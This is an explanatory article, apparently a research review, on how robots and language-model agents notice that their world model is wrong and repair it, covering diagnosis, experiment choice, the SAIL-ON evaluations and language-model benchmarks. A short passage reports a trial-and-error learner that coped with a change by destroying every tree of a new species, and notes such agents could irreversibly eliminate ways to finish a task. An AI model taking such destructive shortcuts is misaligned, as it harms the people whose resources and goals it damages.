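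Rong and colleagues applied the theory to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Most of the robot's vast number of possible movement sequences make it fall over, so they treated the few useful ones as actions it had yet to discover. The robot found several ways of walking, both forwards and backwards. Random search through a finite list of movements gives a constant D(t), so the condition holds. In a less well-defined search, the agent may have to guess D(t) with little help from its own failures. A hundred failed tries would happen 50 per cent of the time in the first row of the table and 37 per cent in the third, so they are weak evidence about whether to continue.

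### Asking an expert what is different

A person who knows about towels can spare the robot this search. Innes and Lascarides's agent learns from an expert who comments only when the agent is doing badly, and then says only that another action would have been better in the last step. If the comment mentions an action missing from the agent's model, the agent adds it.

An expert's comments can also reveal a missing variable. Suppose the expert says on Monday that the robot should have picked up the cup immediately instead of drying it, and on Tuesday says the opposite. If both situations look identical to the robot, the advice seems contradictory. The robot asks which variable had different values on the two occasions, and the expert answers "wet". The robot asks a similar question if two situations that look the same earn different rewards.

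This uses the same idea as the test on histories but needs two comments instead of 40 picks. It works quickly because Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake, and that rewards contain no noise. If the expert misspoke even once, the robot could end up searching for a difference that doesn't exist.

When the robot learns about wetness, it has no record of which earlier cups were wet, so it discards its old counts but keeps the probabilities learned from them as a starting point. In two tests, the agent learned near-optimal behaviour, and it learned faster than an agent that started again after each discovery. One test was a small coffee-fetching task in which the agent at first knew only one of six variables and one of four actions. The other was a factory task with 14 variables, 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action.

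Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's shortfall will eventually be within the expert's tolerance, as long as every variable matters to the best course of action. The agent may still not learn everything relevant. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never heard about the umbrella, because staying dry added only a little to its reward. If the expert stops commenting, the agent can conclude that it is doing well enough, but its model may still be incomplete.

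### Corrections that no known feature explains

People also correct robots by pushing them. A robot that learns from such corrections usually has a list of features, such as its distance from the table, and uses each push to estimate how much the person cares about each feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) examines what happens when the person cares about something that isn't on the list.

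In their example, the robot is carrying a coffee mug and the only feature it knows is the distance from the table. If the person pushes the arm down, that feature explains the push, and the robot learns to stay close to the table. If the person instead turns the mug upright, the robot has no feature for the mug's angle. An ordinary learning method treats the turn as information about distance, so the robot learns a preference the person doesn't have, and its behaviour swings back and forth.

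Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate how well its features explain each correction. Twisting the mug is an inefficient way to change its height, so the robot assigns low confidence to the explanation "the person wants it lower". The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes what it has learned. This greatly reduced the unintended learning, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the mug upright.

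Low confidence, like a run of slips, has two possible causes. The person may care about a feature missing from the robot's model, or may have bumped into the arm by accident. Several pushes would help the robot tell which, because accidental bumps push the arm in all directions, while a person who wants the mug upright will keep turning it the same way.

The person could also explain the problem in words. *InterPreT* (2024) uses a language model to turn a person's explanation of why an action can't work into a new predicate and precondition. For example, if the robot is too far away to wash a plate, the new predicate is "close enough", which is true when the distance is less than one metre. The robot can use this predicate immediately because it already measures distance. If someone tells the kitchen robot that the cup is wet, the robot gains a name for the missing feature but still has to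 learn to recognise wetness by camera or touch. Innes and Lascarides avoid this difficulty by assuming that an agent can observe any variable as soon as it knows the variable exists.

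## After an alarm, how does the agent find out what is wrong?

An alarm reports that a prediction and an observation disagree, but it does not reveal why. Suppose the kitchen robot has just tried to pick up a cup, and its camera shows an empty hand. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | In the kitchen | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | The cup is in the hand, but the fingers hide it from the camera | The wrist registers the cup's weight | Correct the state and carry on |
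| Bad luck | The finger motor jerked | Failures follow no pattern | Try again |
| Unseen event | Somebody took the cup | The cup is somewhere the robot could not have dropped it | Find the cup and replan |
| Wrong model | The cup is wet | Failures recur under particular conditions | Change the model |

Which explanation is more likely depends on how reliable the sensors and actions are. Suppose 2 per cent of dry cups slip, and the camera misses 5 per cent of the cups in the hand but never reports a cup that isn't there. In 100 picks, the camera will on average report an empty hand wrongly 4.9 times and correctly twice, so 71 per cent of the alarms are false. If wet cups raise the slip rate to 25 per cent, only 13 per cent of the alarms are false. A second look is therefore a sensible response to an occasional alarm, but camera error is a poor explanation for frequent ones.

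Replanning is enough for the first three explanations, as long as the robot observes the new situation correctly. Mohan and colleagues point out that replanning methods usually assume that the model is accurate enough and that the failure came from noisy information or a rare event. If the pick rule itself is wrong, the planner applies the same rule to the corrected state and proposes another pick.

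### Finding the assumptions that conflict

Consistency-based diagnosis uses logic to narrow down the possible explanations. Raymond Reiter published a general theory of it in 1987, and in the same year Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams described the General Diagnosis Engine, a program that used this method to diagnose faulty circuits. Each prediction relies on assumptions, such as that a certain part works. If the prediction fails, at least one of those assumptions must be false, and the whole set is called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of assumptions that includes at least one from every conflict and has no unnecessary members.

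Suppose the kitchen robot has two hands and can locate a cup by camera or by touch. It tries to pick up the same cup in three ways, and all three attempts fail:

| Attempt | Conflict: at least one of these is at fault |
|---|---|
| Left hand, camera | Left hand, camera, pick rule |
| Right hand, camera | Right hand, camera, pick rule |
| Left hand, touch | Left hand, touch sensor, pick rule |

After the first failure, any one of the three assumptions could be to blame. After the second, the minimal diagnoses are the camera, the pick rule, or both hands together. After the third, only the pick rule can explain all three failures by itself. The other minimal diagnoses each need two faults: the camera and the left hand, the camera and the touch sensor, or both hands. If the rule has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and each of the other parts has an independent 1 per cent chance of being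 faulty, the rule is about a thousand times as likely to be the explanation as any one of these pairs.

The robot learned this much because it varied its attempts. Three failures with the left hand and the camera would have produced the same conflict three times. De Kleer and Williams's program also used probabilities to choose the next measurement, picking the one expected to narrow down the diagnoses most.

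The example ignores failures caused by chance. If a jerky motor could cause any of the failures, the robot would have to add "no random slip" to the assumptions behind each attempt. Knowing that the pick rule is faulty also isn't enough to correct it. De Kleer is one of HYDRA's designers, but Mohan and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing diagnosis methods would work for repairing an agent's own planning model.

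### Explaining a surprise by something unseen

In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars when its operators noticed it was moving less than expected. They could not observe the ground precisely, but they assumed the rover was stuck in loose soil and made a new plan to free it. Reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation in this way is called abduction. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) describes an algorithm that does it automatically.

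The algorithm keeps a history of the agent's actions and observations, together with the events that its model predicts. Suppose the model predicts that a rover has moved from place A to place B, but the next observation shows it still at A. DiscoverHistory can change the history in three ways:

- *Add an unseen event.* Perhaps the rover reached B and then moved again. But a move requires the rover to be trying to move, and by then it had stopped trying, so this creates a new contradiction.
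- *Remove a predicted event.* Perhaps the rover never left A. One of the preconditions of moving must then have been false, for example the one that requires no pit at A.
- *Change a starting fact that the agent cannot observe.* Perhaps there was a pit at A all along.

The second and third changes together remove the contradiction. DiscoverHistory looks for explanations with the fewest changes, so it tries single changes first, then pairs, and so on. Once the agent has inferred the pit, it can discard any later plan that the pit would cause to fail. On modified versions of two standard planning problems, about rovers and satellites, an agent with DiscoverHistory achieved its goals significantly more often than the same agent without it.

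This works because the designer's model already included pits and specified that they stop a rover. Mohan and colleagues regard the method as closer to handling hidden state than to repairing a model. The kitchen robot could use it to infer that a cup had been wet all along only if its rules already linked wetness to slipping. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) relaxes this requirement. Its agent, FoolMeTwice, proposes models of events it did not know about, and in simulations its plans had a significantly lower execution cost than those of an agent that didn't learn such models.

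### HYDRA's search for a repair

HYDRA, whose inconsistency score triggers an alarm when its simulated plan departs too far from what it observed, uses the same score to look for a correction. The designers list the quantities that it may change and a fixed step size for each. In CartPole++, there are 14 quantities, including gravity, the length of the pole, the mass of the cart and the force of a push. The search works as follows:

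1. Start with the unchanged model.
2. Create a set of candidate repairs, each of which moves one quantity up or down by one step.
3. For each candidate, simulate the plan that the agent has just carried out, and score the result against what the agent observed.
4. Take the most promising candidate and extend it by one more step in every possible way.
5. Repeat the last two steps until a repair brings the score below the threshold.

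The most promising repair is the one with the lowest total of inconsistency score and step penalties. If each step adds a penalty of 0.001, a one-step repair that scores 0.030 totals 0.031, so the search extends it before a four-step repair that scores 0.028 and totals 0.032.

With 14 quantities that can each go up or down, there are more than ten trillion possible sequences of nine steps. HYDRA therefore also has a focused search, in which each candidate changes only one quantity in one direction, leaving 28 sequences of that length. This search assumes that the mismatch has a single root cause. Mohan and colleagues justify this by arguing that single faults are by far the most common in real systems, and one fault can disturb many readings. For example, if a robot has turned slightly off course, both its position coordinates will be wrong.

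In their main test, Mohan and colleagues made the cart ten times as heavy. HYDRA's performance fell to about 40 per cent of the maximum, then returned to about 100 per cent in as few as six episodes. One repair it found added 9.0 to the cart's mass, raising it from 1 to the correct value of 10, and changed nothing else. The focused search took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 for the general one. Mohan and colleagues compared HYDRA with a DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error which action to take, which was still at about 40 per cent of optimal performance after 300 episodes.

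HYDRA adapted faster partly because its designers had done some of the diagnosis in advance. They had listed the cart's mass as a repairable quantity, with a step size that led exactly to the correct value. HYDRA cannot add a precondition, an effect or a new process, so it could lower its estimate of the kitchen robot's success rate for picking up cups but could not add "wet" to the model.

A single episode may also contain too little information to identify the right change. When the researchers doubled the force of each push from 10 to 20 newtons, HYDRA consistently estimated it at 20 or 21. When they quadrupled the force, HYDRA's first repair was sometimes wrong, and the agent needed data from later episodes to correct the error.

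Another test raised gravity to 80 metres per second squared, about eight times its normal value. HYDRA kept trying to repair its model, but no repair restored control because the force on the cart and pole was too strong. Even a perfect model could only have shown that no plan would work. An agent that judges its diagnosis only by whether performance recovers cannot tell a wrong diagnosis from a correct one when no plan can work.

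### Does a repair that fits reveal the cause?

HYDRA correctly blamed the mass of the cart, but a weaker push would have had a similar effect. The original cart weighs 1 kilogram, the pole 0.1, and each push has a force of 10 newtons. Ignoring the swing of the pole, the acceleration is the force divided by the total mass:

| Model | Force (N) | Total mass (kg) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
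| Original | 10 | 1.1 | 9.09 |
| Heavier cart | 10 | 10.1 | 0.99 |
| Weaker push | 1 | 1.1 | 0.91 |

Each repair takes nine steps in HYDRA, so preferring small repairs does not help choose between them. Their predictions differ slightly, but the search stops at the first repair that scores below the threshold, even if another would fit better. Either repair might be good enough to keep the pole upright, but the difference matters to a technician deciding whether to replace the motor, or to the agent if somebody later unloads the cart.

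More pushes of the same kind provide only weak evidence, because both models predict nearly the same result. Letting the pole fall without pushing would be a better test, since a falling pole shoves a light cart roughly nine times as far as a heavy one. *A domain-independent framework for effective experimentation in planning* makes the more general point that there are usually several ways to correct a model, so the system has to experiment to choose between them.

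An agent that has to act before it can experiment can keep several explanations open. Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, in *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, describe Coltrane, which writes each explanation as a small program that predicts observations with probabilities. Suppose Coltrane is playing Monopoly and finds that the price of a property has doubled. It might consider three hypotheses:

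- All the rents on that property have doubled too.
- The purchase price of every property of that colour has doubled.
- Only this one price has changed.

Coltrane plans its next move using its current confidence in each hypothesis. If a player then pays the normal rent on the property, that rules out the first hypothesis, and a normal price for another property of the same colour would rule out the second. Bayes' rule can't reveal that all the hypotheses are wrong, so Coltrane also uses statistical tests to check whether any of them fits the data. If none does, it generates new ones by making small changes to the old ones.

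In tests on Monopoly and a version of Minecraft, Coltrane's performance dropped when the rules changed but typically recovered within a fraction of a game. The preference for small changes suits these games, where the experimenters altered only a few rules, but it can mislead elsewhere. For example, lowering the kitchen robot's predicted success rate from 98 to 75 per cent is a smaller change than adding a predicate for wetness, and it fits the overall number of slips just as well.

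### Choosing an experiment

A repair can work even when the agent has misdiagnosed the problem. Cups straight from the dishwasher are hot as well as wet. Suppose the kitchen robot wrongly concludes that heat makes them slip and starts leaving them to cool for an hour. The next 20 picks succeed because the cups have also dried in that time, but the robot will still drop a cold cup that somebody has just rinsed. More successful picks after waiting won't reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict them. The robot can test the explanations by wiping a cup dry and picking it up while it is still hot. The cup should slip if heat is the cause, but not if water is.

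*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that chooses experiments and rewrites its own model. It starts with a physics simulator that predicts how solid objects move and collide but lacks other processes, such as glue setting or a fan blowing. A language model adds the missing processes as code. For example, the agent might find that two glued blocks stayed together in one lift but came apart in another, although they looked the same both times. It can then add a hidden timer that counts how long the blocks have been touching and a rule that they bond after a certain time, which it estimates from its records.

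Before each step of a plan, the agent records what the step should achieve. If a check fails, the plan stops by default, and the agent can change the plan, gather more data, re-estimate the numbers in its program or rewrite the program. To help choose, it replays its recorded actions in the simulator with different numbers. If some set of numbers reproduces the observations, the program may only need new numbers. If even the best set for a recording leaves errors more than about twice the expected size, EMPIRIC sets that recording aside and reports it as evidence that a process is missing.

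EMPIRIC scores a possible experiment by how much its result should reveal. The agent draws a sample of plausible settings and calculates, for each one, the probability r that a yes-or-no check will come out true. The score is

information = H(average of r) − average of H(r)

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. In the cup example, suppose heat and water are equally likely causes. After an hour's wait, both explanations predict a 98 per cent chance of success, so the score is zero. If the robot wipes a hot cup, the heat explanation predicts a 20 per cent chance of success and the water explanation 98 per cent, so the score is about 0.54 bits.

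However, EMPIRIC applies this formula only to different settings of one program. It has no probabilities for rival programs, so the language model would have to propose both heat and water and decide which to test. Coltrane keeps an explicit set of rival explanations, but it was tested in games rather than on noisy physical objects.

Liang and colleagues tested EMPIRIC in five simulated worlds that involved dominoes, glue, balloons, boiling water and fans. Each agent did five runs in each world, and in each run it had to solve every task, including a new arrangement at the end. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Opus 5.

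| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| Agent with the true physics supplied | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| EMPIRIC without built-in parameter fitting | 20 |
| Agent that writes a model from scratch | 16 |
| Agent with no simulator supplied | 16 |
| Agent with the scene and physics engine supplied | 14 |

The last three agents could also write predictive programs and sometimes did, so EMPIRIC's advantage seems to come from having a physics simulator to extend and a systematic way to fit and check the additions. Uncertainty mattered most with the balloons, because the agent could not undo a release. The two reduced versions of EMPIRIC failed five of their ten balloon runs, and in all five failures a balloon burst against the ceiling. The extra modelling lengthened EMPIRIC's median run to 107 minutes, compared with 64 for the agent with no simulator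 supplied.

Liang and colleagues also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot with a fan and two dominoes of unknown mass. The robot used the fan on each domino once. The grey one fell over and slid, but the green one did not move. EMPIRIC then wrote a program for the wind and estimated both masses. The robot's task was to get the green domino into a patch further away. The simulator predicted that the fan alone could not do this, so the robot stood the grey domino upwind to knock the green one over. The green domino slid 9.9 centimetres, and the simulator had predicted 10.1 ± 2.3.

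The prediction was accurate even though the robot had not precisely determined the green domino's mass. The domino did not move, which showed that it was not too light but set no upper limit on its mass. The estimate of about 0.3 kilograms relied on an assumed maximum of 0.4 kilograms. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit cannot show that the program matches the true mechanism, and they tried the physical task only once. The robot's success is better evidence for the program than a fit to old data, because the two-domino arrangement was new, but a different wind program might have predicted a similar slide.

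### Learning a way round the problem

An agent can sometimes recover without a diagnosis. In one Science Birds test, hitting the lower pig first made a platform collapse and block the shot at the other pig. HYDRA moved the lower pig from the top of its target list to the end and so shot at the other pig first, though its model still contained nothing about the platform. This restored a success rate of roughly 50 per cent, while a version that kept the original order failed completely.

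*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) replaces the failed action with a new skill. In its Minecraft-like test world, an agent needs a crafting table, but the table is on fire. The planned action has no effect, so the agent practises from that point by trial and error. It gets a reward when it reaches a state from which its planner can finish the task, and a penalty if it makes the task impossible, for instance by wasting materials. It might learn to fetch water and spray the table, and then run this skill whenever the original action fails.

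With the burning table, the fastest version of RAPid-Learn adapted in about 4,400 steps and then succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Two agents that transferred what they had learned before the change needed about 167,000 and 790,000 steps. The planner helps because the agent only has to learn the missing part of the task. Even so, a real robot would need a long time to make thousands of attempts at a slippery cup.

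RAPid-Learn assumes that whatever is new in the world caused the failure. Two of its three versions therefore favour new objects, new actions and the failed action when they explore. In a test that added a new action but no new object, the version without this preference adapted fastest, in about 1,700 steps compared with 2,000 and 6,800 for the other two. In a kitchen, the preference could lead the robot to investigate a new plant on the counter instead of finding out why the cups are still wet.

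The planner's model also remains wrong. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2024) train a similar skill that can hand control back to the planner at any time. In their example, a robot has to cross a row of cells to switch on a light, but its model does not include doors. After learning to open one door, the robot can get through any number of them, but it still plans as if they did not exist, so it gets stuck at each one before opening it and returning control to the planner. A robot that handled wet glasses this way would reach for the towel only after a glass had slipped.

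## How well do agents detect changes that nobody announced?

In many of the experiments described so far, the researchers who built the agent also chose the changes it faced. A designer who knows a test will involve wet cups can give the robot a moisture sensor, or at least have it record where each cup came from. The robot can then pass the test without being any better at detecting changes its designer never thought of. Holder and colleagues argue that such tests misrepresent what agents can do and often lead to over-engineered systems that fail in real use.

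### Separating the testers from the designers

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tried to prevent this by having ten teams design agents and six other teams evaluate them, with a firewall between the two groups. Each agent also had to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one of them. The domains included Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game ViZDoom, as well as recognising images and human activities.

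The programme sorted possible changes into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess:

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that have no goals of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The other players | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
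| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs you one of yours |
| Environment | Conditions that don't depend on any one thing | Every three turns, all the pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | What other players are trying to achieve | To win, a player must capture one piece of each type |
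| Events | Sequences of changes that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return to the game after a delay |

A player could notice some of these changes much sooner than others. The extra columns are visible before the first move, but the new capture rule becomes apparent only when somebody captures a piece. A program that ignores the clock will never detect that its opponent is taking longer over each move, but it will play as well as before.

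By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one. The designers therefore knew what kinds of change to expect, even when they did not know the particular changes. The secrecy also made the results difficult for peer reviewers to verify.

### Scoring detection and performance

A SAIL-ON trial starts with normal games and switches to changed ones at a point the agent does not know. Three measures describe how well the agent detects the switch:

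- *Correctly detected trials* are the share of trials in which the agent reports a change only after it has happened.
- *Delay* is the number of changed games that pass before the report, averaged over the correctly detected trials.
- *False alarms* are the share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one.

The share of correct detections can be misleading without the delay. Suppose the change always comes after 5 to 20 normal games. An agent that ignored the games and always reported a change in the 21st would be scored as correct in every trial, with no false alarms. Only its average delay of 7.5 games would suggest that it was ignoring the games, unless the testers also included some trials with no change.

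Two ratios describe how well the agent performs its task. Both compare it with a baseline agent that has no means of adapting to novelty. Suppose the baseline scores 0.90 before the change and 0.36 after it, and the agent scores 0.72 after it:

```
novelty reaction performance    0.72 / 0.90            = 0.80
performance task improvement    0.72 / (0.72 + 0.36)   = 0.67
```

The reaction ratio shows that the agent performs 80 per cent as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the normal world. The improvement ratio compares the two agents in the changed world, where 0.5 would mean they did equally well. If the change had been harmless and the baseline had still scored 0.90, the reaction ratio would be the same, but the improvement ratio would fall to 0.44. Neither ratio depends on whether the agent reported the change, so researchers can compare detection with performance.

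### Does detecting a change help?

In SAIL-ON, agents' performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Holder and colleagues do not give the figures behind this finding, but one team's detailed results show how it can happen.

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent from Tufts University that has to make a pogo stick in a version of Minecraft while a rival competes for the same materials. The basic agent compares the effects of its actions with its planning rules. An optional neural network predicts what the other characters will do and flags unlikely actions. The trial-and-error learner from RAPid-Learn, also optional, replaces actions that have stopped working. The agent faced 288 changes, each in three trials of 50 games. The table shows percentages,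 with performance measured by the reaction ratio.

| Version of the agent | Correctly detected | False alarms | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 83.3 | 3.2 | 73.5 |
| With the model of other characters | 86.1 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| With the trial-and-error learner | 84.7 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| With both | 88.7 | 1.6 | 68.1 |
| Detection from images only | 56.6 | 34.1 | – |

The version with both parts was the best at detecting changes but the worst at making pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues think the two parts interfered with each other. When the learner experimented, it altered the surroundings, and the other characters reacted. The model of other characters then flagged their behaviour as new, which led to more investigation. Every action loses points, so the extra investigation lowered the score. The researchers ran each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due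 to chance.

Across the ten categories of change in this test, better detection went with slightly worse performance (a correlation of about −0.4). The basic agent detected only 61 per cent of changes in other characters' actions, yet it performed at 103 per cent of the baseline's normal level. It detected 92 per cent of changes to the environment, such as a wind that altered how it moved, but performed at 44 per cent of that level.

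Detection could still be useful despite this correlation. The basic agent detects changes mainly when its plans go wrong, so it is likely to miss changes that do little harm, which are also the easiest to cope with. For example, it did not notice when the rival began collecting diamonds first, but its planner happened to collect diamonds early anyway. Comparing different agents on the same changes is a fairer test, and in that comparison the results for the version with both parts give some support to SAIL-ON's lesson.

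The designers had also seen 216 of the 288 changes during development, and the overall figures combine these with the 72 secret ones. In a separate test, the designers set the image detector's threshold using changes they knew about, and it then raised false alarms in 19 per cent of normal games. When an outside team tested it with nine secret changes, the false alarm rate rose to 30 per cent, above the level the designers had chosen. The detector also caught more of the changed games (85 per cent, up from 67), probably because the secret changes were easier to see.

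### When coping is not enough

An agent can cope without detecting a change if it gets feedback from its actions and can fail a few times without serious harm. Games usually meet both conditions, because each new game starts afresh. In one of the Tufts tests, a new species of tree produced no rubber. The trial-and-error learner solved this by destroying every tree of that species, so that the planner could choose only the old kind. A kitchen robot could likewise solve its problem with wet cups by throwing them all out. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their learner might eliminate every way of completing the task if the world does not reset and actions are irreversible.

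Average scores can also hide this kind of harm. Suppose two robots each run 40 errands after cups start arriving wet. Robot A never detects the change, drops and breaks the first five cups, and then finds a grip that works by chance. Robot B detects the change after breaking one cup, spends the next seven errands investigating without breaking anything, and then succeeds every time. Robot A completes 35 errands and Robot B completes 32, so Robot A scores better on SAIL-ON's ratios. But if each broken cup cancels the value of ten completed errands, Robot A's net score is −15 and Robot B's is 22.

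A detector can also alert a person, a benefit the two ratios do not measure. SAIL-ON's lesson therefore applies best to agents that work alone on tasks where failure does little harm. It gives little reason to leave a detector off a robot that can break things or hurt someone.

### People and programs in Angry Birds

Detection scores also depend heavily on which changes the testers choose. HYDRA's reward monitor had an AUC of 0.91 for one change in Science Birds and 0.53 for another. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposed a measure of how hard a change in Angry Birds is to detect, but Holder and colleagues still see no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. One alternative is to test people on the same changes.

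*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people and programs detect unannounced changes. It used eight changes, one of each SAIL-ON type, and paired each with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, for 40 combinations. The 47 volunteers, who were not experienced players, played up to four normal levels followed by four changed ones, and said after each level whether they had noticed anything new. They detected the change correctly in 96 per cent of trials, nearly always in the first changed level. The two best programs, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, detected it correctly in about 45 per cent of trials and needed eight to ten levels on average to do so.

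This gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The programs' detectors monitored only how often the program passed a level, whereas people could see a pig of a new colour before they fired a shot. Even a program that shot at random detected the change correctly in about 28 per cent of trials, which suggests that the pass rate is a crude signal. The researchers also asked people about novelty after every level, which may have made them look for it. Gamage and colleagues describe detection in their test as trivial in principle, because the normal solution always stops working after the change.

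People detected changes less reliably when they could not see them until they had taken a shot. They detected a stronger updraught in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent for a new colour. In the situation where the stronger updraught required only a slight adjustment of aim, people who missed it did as well as those who noticed it. In some other situations, people who took longer to detect the change also passed fewer levels.

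Detecting a change does not help an agent that has no suitable way to respond to it. Gamage and colleagues told another group of programs when the change occurred. Some of these programs learned to cope with several changes, such as a new fan that blew objects sideways. But when the slingshot moved from the left of the scene to the right, none of them passed any levels, because they aimed with a tool that could not handle the new position. People passed 97 per cent of the later levels with the same change.

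### Can language models tell that the rules have changed?

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a way of testing what an agent has learned about how an environment works. The agent first explores without a goal and can reset the environment at any time. It must then use what it learned in a modified version of that environment. The paper's benchmark, AutumnBench, applies WorldTest to 43 small worlds made of coloured squares. Some of these worlds imitate real processes such as plant growth.

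In one of the three tasks in each world, a rule changes partway through, and the agent must identify the first step at which something happens that the old rules do not allow. The instructions state that one rule will change, but not which one or when, so the task is easier than detecting a change the agent has no reason to expect.

An agent gets full marks for naming the right step or the one before it, and nothing for naming an earlier one. If the change comes at step t\* and the agent names a later step t, the score is

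score = 1.377 / (1 − x e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t/t\*

If the change comes at step 20, an answer of step 40 scores 0.71 and an answer of step 100 scores 0.25. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer.

Across all three tasks, people scored 90.2 per cent and o3, the best of the first five language models tested, scored 27.5. To represent an engaged person, Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score among 20 attempts at each problem rather than the average. They later tested a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9 per cent overall. It did worst at detecting changes, scoring 19.8 per cent, slightly less than it would have scored by always naming a step long after the change. For each world in which it got full marks, it must have got nothing in at least four others, either by naming a step before the change or by giving no valid answer. Stronger models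 have since appeared, so this score is not a limit on what language models can do.

An accurate model of the old rules is not enough for this task either. Warrier and colleagues gave one program the exact rules of each world, and it still scored lower than people. It looked for changes by acting at random, but in two of the worlds, a random agent never triggered the change within 1,000 steps.

An agent also needs a way to tell a changed rule from ordinary chance. Warrier and colleagues suggest comparing how surprising an observation is with how surprising the model expects observations to be on average. The agent reports a change when

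−log p(observation) > κ × H

where p is the probability the model gave to what happened, H is the entropy of its prediction, and κ is a threshold tuned on other data. If the kitchen robot expects 2 per cent of picks to fail, one failure is about 40 times as surprising as its average observation. If it expects 25 per cent to fail, a failure is only 2.5 times as surprising. With κ set at 10, the robot would report a change after a single slip in the first case, but never in the second.

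How people explored may help explain their higher scores. Resets and waiting to see what happened each made up about an eighth of their different actions. For each of the first five models, the two together made up less than 7 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to check whether an action still has the same result. Warrier and colleagues have not tested whether more resets would improve the models' scores. They found that models often kept relying on the original rules after recognising that new observations contradicted them.

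### When the instructions do not mention a change

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models without telling them whether or when a rule would change. In each test, the model handles 12 batches of eight cases, choosing one of four actions of increasing strength for each case. A hidden rule determines which action is best. For example, a model looking after a factory machine might have to learn that high vibration and high temperature both call for stronger action. Before each batch, the model can invent cases and see how well each action would work.

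After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes in two ways. A new factor replaces one of the relevant factors, and the effect of a second factor reverses. In the factory, humidity might replace temperature, and low vibration might become the warning sign. To see what the models had noticed, Wang and colleagues asked them to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end, then compared the differences between the two descriptions with the real changes. The table shows the five models with the highest accuracy, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is perfect.

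| Model | Accuracy | Changes identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 0.10 |

Among the six models that had learned something useful before the change, accuracy fell by an average of 27 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, their accuracy was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level. In 36 per cent of the tests that Wang and colleagues could compare, the model gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change.

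The models were better at detecting that a factor had been replaced than that one had reversed. In 18 per cent of tests they identified the replacement but missed the reversal, while in only 4 per cent they identified the reversal but missed the replacement. To detect a reversal, a model has to treat something it has already learned as possibly wrong. Models that repeated some of their old test cases after the change tended to identify more of what had changed. But when Wang and colleagues made the models test more cases, accuracy fell by 2 points on average, so the choice of cases seems to matter more than the number.

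Here, unlike in SAIL-ON, the four most accurate models were also the four best at identifying the changes, in the same order. A more capable model is likely to do better at both, so this does not prove that noticing the changes made the models more accurate. When Wang and colleagues removed the change, average accuracy rose by 6 points, but GPT-6 Sol's stayed almost the same.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an explicit check for changed rules in language-model agents. The check triggers when recent observations contradict the agent's model, and then lets the agent consider a wider range of rules. It triggered every time before the agent successfully adapted to a new rule. In four other cases, it correctly detected the change, but the agent then chose the wrong rule or ran out of steps. These results include only tests in which the check triggered or the agent adapted,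 so they don't measure how many changes went unnoticed.

*EvoBelief* (2026) uses a more cautious agent, which normally acts on a learned rule only after independent evidence has confirmed it. After an unannounced change, this agent at first did no better than the comparison agent. Its lead was largest later, once it had confirmed the new rule. But a version that acted on each rule after a single supporting observation did about as well, probably because actions in that test always had the same result. In a noisier world, one lucky success could lead that version to treat a wet cup as safe to lift.

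## What has happened when deployed systems acted on a wrong picture of the world?

Investigators have used records to work out in detail what changed, and when, in two incidents with driverless taxis and a series of break-ins by language-model agents. Experimenters running a benchmark already know this because they make the changes themselves.

### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reported. She survived with serious injuries.

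The taxi's software had classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over can be sensible after a side impact, because a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. But the woman was underneath the car, so it should have stayed where it was.

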